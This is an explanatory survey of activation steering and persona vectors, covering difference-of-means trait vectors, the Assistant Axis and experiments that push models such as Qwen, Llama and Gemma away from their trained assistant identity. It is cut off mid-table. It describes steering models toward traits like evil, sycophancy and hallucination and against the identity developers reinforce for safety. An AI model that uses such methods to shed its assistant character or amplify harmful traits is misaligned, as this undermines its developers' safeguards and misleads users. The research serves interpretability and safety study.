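# Activation steering and persona vectors for eliciting non-assistant characters from chat models

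## The assistant character and the activations behind it

A chat model is a language model that answers its users as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Activation steering changes how the model writes by adding a set of numbers to its internal state partway through the computation, without changing the user's prompt or the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). The right numbers can make a model more flattering, funnier, or less inclined to speak as an assistant. A persona vector is a set of such numbers that corresponds to one character trait. These methods are of interest partly because the models underneath chat products can write as many different people, even though the products mostly use a single character.

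### How one voice became the default

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model by training it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, such as books, news, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story about two former colleagues, Linda and David. Linda wants a reference from David for a job that he secretly wants too, and he writes her a lukewarm one. To continue a story like that plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each character wants. The same goes for a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum. A base model therefore continues in whatever voice the preceding text makes likely, rather than in a fixed voice.

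The second stage, post-training, uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Developers adjust the weights to make the Assistant's turns more helpful, more accurate and less harmful, which produces an instruct model. This model still predicts text, but the text is now nearly always the Assistant's next turn. A base model can also play the Assistant, but unlike an instruct model, it needs a prompt that establishes the character. One early recipe put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

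Base and instruct models respond differently when given a text to continue. To build collections of machine-written English and Czech, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) gave base models just the opening of a text, and they continued it. Instruct models needed an explicit request to continue, because without one they tended to analyse the text, summarise it or answer questions about it.

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training makes non-assistant characters less likely to appear but does not erase them, and there is decent evidence for this view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions taken from early pre-training checkpoints still steer the finished instruct model, which would be odd if post-training had rebuilt the model's set of characters from scratch. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, and they point out that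 representations left over from pre-training may be the easiest to find, which would bias the evidence in favour of their view.

### What losing range looks like

An instruct model asked to play another character often keeps some of its assistant identity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B, an instruct model from Alibaba, that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it in China. When they told it that it was a debugger and asked its name, it said Qwen. When they steered the same model away from its assistant character, it said as the economist that it came from São Paulo, and as the debugger that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

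Losing character range here means that a model plays fewer distinct characters, or plays them less fully. The unsteered Qwen can presumably discuss inflation well, but by default it doesn't play a person who is an economist. Lu and colleagues chose roles close to the assistant for this test because unsteered models tended to keep their AI identity in them, so the example shows the failure at its clearest but is little evidence of how common it is across all roles.

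The assistant character's persistence is partly deliberate. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards the model, Beam, for maintaining its identity as a helpful AI assistant trained by Reflection. The training includes adversarial questions meant to make Beam abandon that identity. Reflection did this for safety, because earlier research had found that departures from the assistant character predict misaligned behaviour.

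A model's range can also narrow in tone, as well as in details such as names and birthplaces. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, sorted replies to personal problems into five approaches, one of which, "Healer", is reassuring and supportive. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, Healer replies made up 26.9% of the base model's advice and 74.0% of the final instruct model's. This is good evidence that training can narrow tone, because it follows one model through its training stages. The cause is less settled for the wider claim that models given many different personas play them too much alike. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) calls alignment training a plausible but unproven contributor.

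### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Steering acts on the inside of a language model, which handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an older model used in early steering work). The vector then passes through a stack of layers (80 in Llama 3.3 70B). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron processes the information at the current token. Both steps add their results to the vector.

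The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a model processing the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" forward to "Jordan". Later steps combine the two into a representation of the athlete and retrieve the fact that he plays basketball. Attention then carries that fact to "plays", where the model uses it to predict "basketball".

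Because activations are lists of numbers, researchers can treat them as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions in this space correspond to concepts a person would recognise. In word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Researchers later found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased the activations along it, the model started writing about the bridge.

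*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples; for instance, models appear to store the days of the week as a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models, but grants that straight lines approximate many recognisable features over a useful range. Hardly anything could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues observe that much work on steering assumes it, and that a result for one feature in one model does not carry over to others.

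Steering requires only that the weak version hold for the trait and model in question. The assistant character itself seems to leave traces of this kind. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower directions, and found some that bring out the Assistant. Strengthening most of these during a role-play brought the Assistant back in place of the character, even after the character had spoken.

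### The steering equation

Most of the methods in this field come down to one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, a list of the same length, and α is the steering strength, a single number. The sum h′ replaces h in the rest of the computation. For example, using three numbers instead of the usual thousands, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0.5, 1, 0) and α is 2, then h′ is (3, 1, 0.5). A negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists half a dozen well-known methods that share this equation and differ mainly in where v comes from.

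Researchers most often compute v as a difference of means. They collect activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Features the two groups share, such as grammar or topic, should largely cancel.

The choice of layer affects the result, and the steered layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the stack. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which steering at late layers had essentially no effect. They interpret this as a sign that the earlier layers have already determined what kind of answer the model will give.

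*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) distinguishes the token position where researchers extract the vector from the one where they add it back. Some researchers add it at a single token, some at every token of the response, and some at every token of both the prompt and the response. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the last two options for personality traits and found no substantial difference.

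Strength is awkward to set because a given α doesn't correspond to a fixed change in behaviour. The same value can barely affect one trait and wreck the output on another. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate controller with its own strength setting. In one model, aiming for the same moderate score took a setting of 1.22 for "evil" and 0.61 for "hallucinating". Lu and colleagues scale their vectors to the average size of the activations at the chosen layer, so their strength values are at least relative to the model's own activations.

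### Three methods from 2023

Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by optimisation, which took a fairly large amount of computation for each vector. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a method called activation addition. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations as it reads a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the love vector continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

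They also conjectured that steering might produce text that prompting cannot. A model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the mechanisms needed to write eloquent mathematics, yet correctly assign such text a low probability, so that no prompt elicits it. Steering might activate the mechanisms for eloquence and mathematics together. The hope behind using steering for characters is similar.

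A vector made from a single pair of prompts is noisy, and it requires an opposite for the target concept. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for an opposite. Activations share a large common offset from zero, so the plain average over a set of fantasy stories is mostly offset and only a little fantasy. Mean-centring subtracts the average over general text. To check the method, Jorgensen and colleagues looked up which words each vector pointed towards. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same list, headed by "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted" and "mystical". This matters a good deal for characters, because a character such as a ghost has no opposite in the way that "love" has "hate".

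Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with the noise by using hundreds of pairs. In contrastive activation addition, or CAA, each pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers attached, x⁺ showing the behaviour and x⁻ its opposite. The vector is the average difference in activations at the answer letter:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

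Panickssery and colleagues then added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. When told that people should eat only dessert, Llama 2 7B Chat called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at a strength of 2, and explained the case for a balanced diet at −2. Larger strengths degraded the writing. CAA became a standard baseline. Later persona vectors also use averaged activations, but take them from the model's own free-form answers. The Assistant Axis is also a difference of means, between activations for the default assistant and those for many role-played characters.

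### Trait, role, character, persona

A trait is a disposition, such as humour or sycophancy, that many speakers could share. A role is a part to play, such as economist, ghost or chatbot user. A character is the particular identity that speaks, with whatever name, history and manner the model gives it. For example, Alex Carter is a character, debugger is the role, and dry humour would be a trait.

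Researchers use "persona" for all of these. Persona vectors, as usually defined, are directions for traits, while Lu and colleagues build their "persona space" from roles. Kumar and colleagues use the word for the approach taken in a single reply. Beckmann and Butlin reserve it for a stable profile that one can recognise on another occasion, which excludes many characters a model plays only once.

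Confusing traits with roles matters in practice, because successfully steering a model toward a trait does not guarantee that it will adopt a new role. A vector that makes the assistant funnier may leave the rest of its character unchanged. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same personality specification gave readers a different impression depending on the role and style paired with it.

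### How researchers score the results

Most studies use a judge model, a second language model that scores each steered response against a written rubric, because there are often thousands of responses, too many to score by hand. The judge commonly scores trait expression, which is how strongly the response shows the target trait, and coherence, which is whether the response is intelligible. Both scores usually run from 0 to 100. The judge assigns them separately because an oversteered model can produce text that is clearly "evil" and also close to gibberish.

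To compare methods fairly, researchers often set a minimum coherence score. Jin and colleagues use 75. They try each method at a range of strengths, discard those whose average coherence falls below 75, and report the highest trait expression among the rest. The minimum can greatly affect the results. On Qwen3-8B, CAA reached 89.9 for sycophancy under this rule but only 3.3 for evil.

Roles fit a numerical scale less well, and Lu and colleagues instead had their judge label each response as fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing (the model shows some of the role but still identifies as an AI), or not role-playing.

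Judges seem reasonably consistent with one another. *PERSONA* (2026) repeated its trait scoring with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found high agreement. Researchers less often check whether judges agree with people. Lu and colleagues did so for a judge of harmful content, which matched a human rater on 91.6% of 200 responses. Even a perfect coherence judge could give full marks to an economist character who has a stock biography and shows no knowledge of economics, because it scores only whether the text is intelligible.

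## Persona vectors: directions for single traits

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for building a persona vector from a plain-language description of a trait. Much of the later work on trait steering copies it with small changes. The method is appealing partly because language models write the instructions, generate the answers and grade them, so nobody has to collect examples of the trait by hand.

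### From a description to a direction

Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong language model receives a trait's name and a short definition, then writes pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). For the trait "humorous", one prompt in each pair tells the chat model to be funny and the other tells it to be serious. Heyman and Vandeputte reused the original setup, which has five prompts for the trait, five against it, 20 questions for building the vector and another 20 for testing it. The chat model answers each of the first 20 questions ten times under each prompt, which produces 1,000 answers meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show its opposite.

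Both groups answer the same questions, so that the vector doesn't capture a difference in subject along with the trait. The questions cover a wide range of subjects. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) lists one on exercise and health and another on what makes a good cup of coffee. The answers also have to come from the model being steered, since researchers need its activations as it writes.

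A judge model then scores every answer for the trait and for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte drop any answer with a coherence score below 50, any "funny" answer that scores below 50 for humour, and any "serious" answer that scores above 50 for humour. Without this filter, answers in which the model ignored its instructions would make the two groups more alike. The filter can also remove too many answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a larger version with 240 questions and 2,400 answers per trait, and kept all the answers if fewer than five in either group passed the filter, which happened only for "evil".

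In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to write any answers when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, leaving no answers to average. The method can only find a direction for a trait that the model will act out when prompted, which limits its use for eliciting characters that prompting can't.

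For each surviving answer, researchers average the activations over all its tokens. *SYNC* (2026) gives the reason, which is that a persona belongs to a response as a whole. They then take the difference of means between the two groups:

v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ a⁺ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ a⁻

Here S⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, S⁻ is the set of answers that show its opposite, and each a is the average activation for one answer.

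This gives a separate vector for every layer. Researchers steer with several of them and keep the one that raises the trait score most. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layer was usually the 20th in Qwen3-8B and the 15th in gpt-oss-20b, so a layer that works well in one model may work poorly in another. For Qwen3-8B, testing five layers at six steering strengths took nearly ten hours per trait on one GPU.

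### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, and each activation has only two entries. Suppose a model answers a question about exercise and a question about coffee, once when instructed to be funny and once when instructed to be serious. Its funny answer about exercise has two tokens, with activations (6, 2) and (8, 6), which average to (7, 4). The table gives the average for each of the four answers.

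| Question | Funny | Serious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | (7, 4) | (5, −1) | (2, 5) |
| Coffee | (1, 6) | (−3, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Mean | (4, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |

The persona vector is (3, 4). The answers about exercise have a much larger first number than the answers about coffee, whether or not they are funny. The subtraction cancels this effect of the topic because each group has one answer on each topic.

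To steer, first divide the vector by its length, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This leaves (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Now suppose that the model is writing a new answer, that the activation at the current token is (4, −3), and that activations at this layer have an average length of 5. With a strength of 0.4, the steered activation is

h′ = (4, −3) + 0.4 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, −1.4)

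A projection measures how far an activation lies along a direction. For a direction of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Here the projection was 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0 before steering and 2 afterwards. The serious answers average 1.4 and the funny ones 6.4, so this was a gentle push. The model would receive the same push at every later token.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses the same formula:

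h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length, or norm, of the activations in the model being steered, and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. The strength c then has a plain meaning: at 0.4, the added vector is 40% as long as a typical activation. Without μ, a push of length 2 would swamp a layer whose activations have a length of 0.5 and do almost nothing in one where they have a length of 500.

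Real models differ by about that much. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among similar texts. The average variance per entry was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a typical deviation is several hundred times larger in Gemma. They scaled the steering by the length of the activation but still used strengths ten times smaller for Gemma. Scaling therefore removes most of the mismatch between models, but a strength of 0.1 may still have different effects in different models.

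### Do the traits survive assistant training?

If post-training only makes non-assistant characters less likely, as Marks and colleagues argue, directions for those characters' traits should exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors* tested this for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The study used 17 checkpoints, the first saved after 4.2 billion tokens of training text and the last after 6.1 trillion.

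Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers wrote the instructions as descriptions of a man named Alex. For humour, they described him in one version as finding humour in everything and in the other as serious by nature. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works". The rest of the procedure was much the same.

The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Earlier checkpoints produced incoherent text or failed to show the trait, so the filter left nothing to average. The directions may have existed earlier in a form that this method can't detect. Traits developed at different speeds. Steering toward evil was near full strength almost as soon as it worked, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. At 21 billion tokens, the humour vector turned a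 continuation about how refrigerators work into a mild exchange about whether it was a freezer or an icebox, which the judge scored 39.6 out of 100.

To test whether any push of this size would have had the same effect, the researchers tried random directions of equal length and vectors made from the same answers with the labels shuffled. Both left the trait scores close to where they started, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. This is good evidence that the directions carry information about the traits. Some effects were still modest. In the final base model, the evil vector raised the average score by 11 points, from 1.5 to 12.5, with a standard deviation of more than 26. A spread that wide suggests that some continuations became clearly malicious while many hardly changed.

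Vectors from early checkpoints steer the finished instruct model, but those from later checkpoints steer it more strongly. The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0, so 0.3 is a real resemblance, but it corresponds to an angle of over 70 degrees. The study describes the early and late vectors as one direction persisting through training, which is a little strong for the earliest ones. It seems fairer to say that pre-training produces a rough version early and keeps refining it. Lu and colleagues likewise found that the Assistant Axis is present in base models.

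Post-training then changes how strongly the model responds. OLMo-3's developers post-trained it in three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate sample answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics.

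Lambert sets out the mathematics of DPO. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and let π_ref be the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. DPO adjusts the weights to increase

log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

The model can increase this quantity by making the chosen answer more likely or the rejected answer less likely. In practice both often become less likely, and the rejected answer falls further.

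In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector, which makes sense because the sample answers are polite. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened during DPO, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors* attributes the drop to preference data that penalises harmful content. That may be part of the cause, but Lambert reports that OLMo-3's chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so each pair mainly contrasts a good answer with a poor one. *Tracing Persona Vectors* didn't vary the preference data, so it can't show which feature of the data caused the drop.

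The researchers repeated the work on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different mix of text. Its earliest available checkpoint is at 1.4% of pre-training, too late to test the 0.22% figure, but all the traits they steered were already present. Apertus's instruct version showed less suppression overall, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it. So the claim that early directions survive assistant training holds for most of the traits in both models, but for evil it depends on the model.

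Four traits is a small sample, and Zeng and colleagues give a broader picture of which traits remain after assistant training. They tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on 53 traits drawn from therapy, teaching, agentic work (carrying out tasks with some independence) and general personality. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 on it and steering added no more than 10 points, "steerable" if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points, and "intractable" if steering failed to produce it.

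| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 | 1 (evil) |

All nine traits of agentic work, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 therapy traits as desirable. Six of those seven were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable ones were. In Qwen3-8B, steering added most to hyperbole, impoliteness, rigidity about protocol, hallucination, and enmeshment (over-involvement with a patient).

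Some of this pattern comes from the scale, because a trait that already scores 85 can't gain 20 points. Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, including for its own answers, and ran no random-vector controls. The main result, that persona vectors have the largest effect on traits the assistant shows least, is still plausible. It is encouraging for anyone who wants a character unlike the assistant, though the traits that respond best are mostly exaggerated mannerisms.

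### One trait name, several directions

"Evil" can describe quite different characters, and the vector depends on which of them the extraction text elicits. *Tracing Persona Vectors* compared three ways of eliciting evil from the final OLMo-3 base model: the usual description of Alex, short dialogues that stopped just before Alex spoke, and a story for the model to continue. Description was the most efficient, with 72% of its answers passing the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues.

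All three vectors raised evil scores, including on formats they didn't come from. But the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, so they were different directions. They also produced different kinds of evil characters. The researchers sorted the steered text by psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common with every vector. Wounded ego appeared more often with the description vector, and harm for an ideal with the dialogue vector, which rarely produced harm for pleasure.

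The choice of judge mattered much less. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for filtering and scoring, each trait's new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one.

A persona vector is therefore better understood as an average over particular examples of a trait than as the model's single representation of it. This could help with character work, since a writer who wants a vain villain could extract the vector from text about vain villains. However, the evidence comes from one trait. On Apertus, the same comparison also gave three distinct directions, but dialogue brought out more sadism and wounded ego there, so the kind of villain each format produces seems to vary by model.

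### Detecting a trait and causing it

Researchers also use persona vectors to detect traits. Lambert describes projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt onto a persona vector, which predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait before the model generates any of it. Several studies from 2026 show that a direction that is good for detecting a trait is often not good for producing it.

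A direction used for detection is a probe. A good probe gives clearly different scores to examples with and without the trait, and it can do this by ignoring variation unrelated to the trait. In the worked example, the first number mostly follows the topic, so a probe should rely more on the second. The standard formula for such a probe gives a direction of about (0.41, 0.91), compared with (0.6, 0.8) for the persona vector. Along the probe direction, the funny answers score 6.5 and 5.9 and the serious ones 1.1 and 1.5. Along the persona vector, they score 7.4 and 5.4 against 2.2 and 0.6, which separates the groups less cleanly. But funny answers differ from serious ones along the persona vector, so steering along the probe direction moves the activation partly in a different direction.

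Sadeghi and Becker built a whole range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ measures how much activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w behaves like a probe, and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. They tested directions across this range on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Stronger steering can always have a bigger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

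The best probes scored a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. But the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than to the probes in every model, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. On truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, while on sentiment the two were about equal. Sadeghi and Becker could also predict roughly where steering would work best by assuming that a push changes behaviour only through its component along the difference of means.

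In a real model, a direction that detects something can be almost perpendicular to one that steers it, although the probe and the persona vector point in similar directions in the worked example. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examined whether models recognise made-up entities, such as nonexistent people. One direction separated real from invented entities perfectly from the fifth layer onward, but steering along it barely changed behaviour and made fabrication worse. A different direction, associated with refusal, steered the models but was a weak detector. The cosine similarity between the detecting and steering directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and the gap existed before instruction tuning. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B for conflicting instructions about format. The direction expected to steer best based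 on clean separation alone scored 0.156 on the study's measure of steering, while another scored 0.530.

None of these studies steered toward a character trait, so applying their findings to personas takes some extrapolation. They do support using a difference of means to compute persona vectors, and they give a reason to distrust any trait direction that has only been shown to detect the trait accurately.

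### The Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, studied personality using directions built for prediction. They used the Big Five, a standard model of human personality with five dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Each dimension is a matter of degree, and Frising and Balcells wanted directions that captured the degree of a trait instead of its presence or absence.

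They picked 406 fictional characters, among them Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, and had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each one. For every item the model gave a level of agreement and a short explanation in character. The levels of agreement became the character's trait scores, and the explanations became a description of the character. Frising and Balcells then gave the model each description along with ten ordinary questions and recorded its activations. After averaging the activations of characters with the same score on a trait, they fitted a linear regression:

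s = w · a + b

where s is the trait score, a is the average activation and b is a constant. The fitted weights w are the direction for that trait.

These directions worked well as detectors. They cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait, even though the regression had used no adjectives. The directions for different traits were also nearly perpendicular, so a high score on one didn't imply a high score on another.

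Frising and Balcells first tested steering with a forced choice. They gave the model ten statements, five outgoing ("I make friends easily") and five reserved ("I don't talk a lot"), and it had to select the five that suited it best. As they raised the strength of the extraversion vector, the selection shifted in steps from reserved to outgoing. This worked most reliably with a vector fitted to activations averaged over the prompt. A vector fitted to the prompt's last token didn't steer reliably.

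The effect disappeared when the prompt also described an outgoing character. The model chose outgoing statements at every steering strength tested, including those that should have made it reserved. Steering also had little effect on answers to open-ended questions, such as one about a difficult decision. Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the answers, without a numerical score, and they note that personality may be hard to see in a short answer about a customer complaint.

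The weak results in open text have several possible causes. The directions came from regression, which finds whatever predicts a score, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that such directions can steer poorly. Frising and Balcells also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while most persona-vector work adds it at every token of the answer. Adding it once may be enough to change a choice between listed statements, but the effect may fade over several paragraphs. They couldn't compensate by increasing the strength, because the output became gibberish above 0.4.

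The Big Five traits don't seem to be the obstacle. *PERSONA* built vectors for both ends of all five dimensions from opposed prompts, and Lambert reports that measured personality rose almost linearly with steering strength for nine of the ten vectors (R² above 0.94). The two studies used different methods and measures, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most.

The evidence that a prompt can override a trait vector comes from a forced-choice test of one trait, but it matters for chat models because they often run with a system prompt that describes a helpful assistant. That description may override a trait vector that works on a bare prompt.

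## The Assistant Axis: steering away from the default character

A model steered towards humour may still introduce itself as an AI. To make it speak as a different character, researchers need a direction that corresponds to which character is speaking. Lu and colleagues found a candidate by mapping hundreds of characters in a model's activations and locating the default assistant among them.

### A map of 275 roles

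Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Some are ordinary, such as editor and gamer, and others aren't human, such as ghost, leviathan and hive. Each role has five system prompts. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, including one about people who take credit for others' work.

Three open instruct models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen 3 32B, each answered all 240 questions under each of a role's five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

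A judge labelled how fully each answer played its role. "The Assistant Axis" discarded the answers that didn't play the role and averaged the middle-layer activations of the rest over all response tokens. It averaged full and partial role-play separately, so "robot" could produce one vector for a robot that never mentions being an AI and another for an AI with robotic manners. It kept only vectors based on at least ten answers, which left 377 for Llama, 448 for Gemma and 463 for Qwen.

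The researchers compared these vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. PCA first subtracts the average of all the points, leaving only the differences between them. The first principal component is the direction of greatest spread, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all those before it.

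The table gives an example with four roles. Each role has an invented activation of two numbers, shown after subtracting the average of the four activations. The first component is (0.8, −0.6) and the second is (0.6, 0.8). Each score is a role's projection onto one of these components.

| Role | Activation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | (−5, 10) | −10 | 5 |
| Bard | (−7, −1) | −5 | −5 |
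| Tutor | (1, −7) | 5 | −5 |
| Reviewer | (11, −2) | 10 | 5 |

The squared scores add up to 250 on the first component and 100 on the second, so the first accounts for 250/350, or 71%, of the variance. The first component runs from fantastical roles to professional ones, and the second separates the two solitary roles from the two that need an audience.

The average role vectors have thousands of entries, but a few components capture most of the differences between them. Four components explain 70% of that variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The components explained less of the variance in activations on 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, between 19% and 34%. Lu and colleagues think much of the remainder concerns content and syntax.

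Llama's first component has ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard at one end, and interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The first components of the other two models arrange the roles almost identically, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings (swarm, hive) to fallible individuals (teenager, procrastinator), while in Gemma it runs from informal roles such as bartender to systematic ones such as theorist.

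The components PCA finds depend on the roles that go into it. All three models used the same list, so even though they agree, a list with fewer roles like ghost and leviathan might give a different first component. The vectors for partial role-play may also contribute to this component, because they come from answers in which the model still identifies as an AI. Lu and colleagues support their finding with a similar result from 240 traits, where the first component ran from traits like calm and methodical to traits like flippant and mercurial.

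### From the map to an axis

The default assistant falls near the professional end of the first component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, it lies only 0.03 from that end, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. Its activations most resemble those of roles like generalist, interpreter and synthesizer. The least similar roles include fool, zealot and narcissist in Gemma and Llama, and poet, leviathan and pirate in Qwen.

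Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

v = d − (1/R) Σ rₖ

Here d is the average activation when the model answers as itself, rₖ is the vector for role k, and R is the number of roles. The formula uses only vectors from full role-play. The axis points towards the assistant, so subtracting it steers the model away from the assistant. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models, so the two directions are within about 45 degrees of each other.

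They recommend this definition over the first component because it is safer to use in a new model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the Llama model on the map, the first component didn't clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default assistant wasn't at either end. A difference of means avoids this problem because it always points from the average role to the assistant. For the same reason, any given model will have such an axis, so finding one is not a discovery. The interesting evidence comes from steering along it.

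Lu and colleagues also used the same axis to keep a model in its default character by preventing the activation's projection onto the axis from falling below a set level.

### Asking steered models who they are

The main test used the 50 roles closest to the assistant, such as researcher, lawyer and debugger, where unsteered models tend to keep their AI identity. Lu and colleagues wrote four new system prompts for each role and followed each prompt with one of five questions:

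- Who are you?
- What is your name?
- Where did you come from?
- Are you a large language model?
- Are you role-playing?

This gives 1,000 combinations of prompt and question. The researchers steered at the middle layer, at every token, and varied the strength. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, then classified the speaker in each answer. The main labels were the assistant, a human with a human name or some lived experience, a nonhuman entity with a name like "AccountBot", and a mystical speaker who uses esoteric metaphors. Separate labels covered ambiguous and nonsensical answers.

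All three models left the assistant character more often as the researchers steered further from it, but they left it in different ways.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered away | Steered very strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Often a human, but admits to role-playing | Humans and nonhumans about equally | Mystical speaker |
| Gemma 2 27B | An AI in the role | Mostly nonhumans | Mystical speaker |
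| Qwen 3 32B | An AI in the role | Mostly humans | Invented humans, then a mystical speaker |

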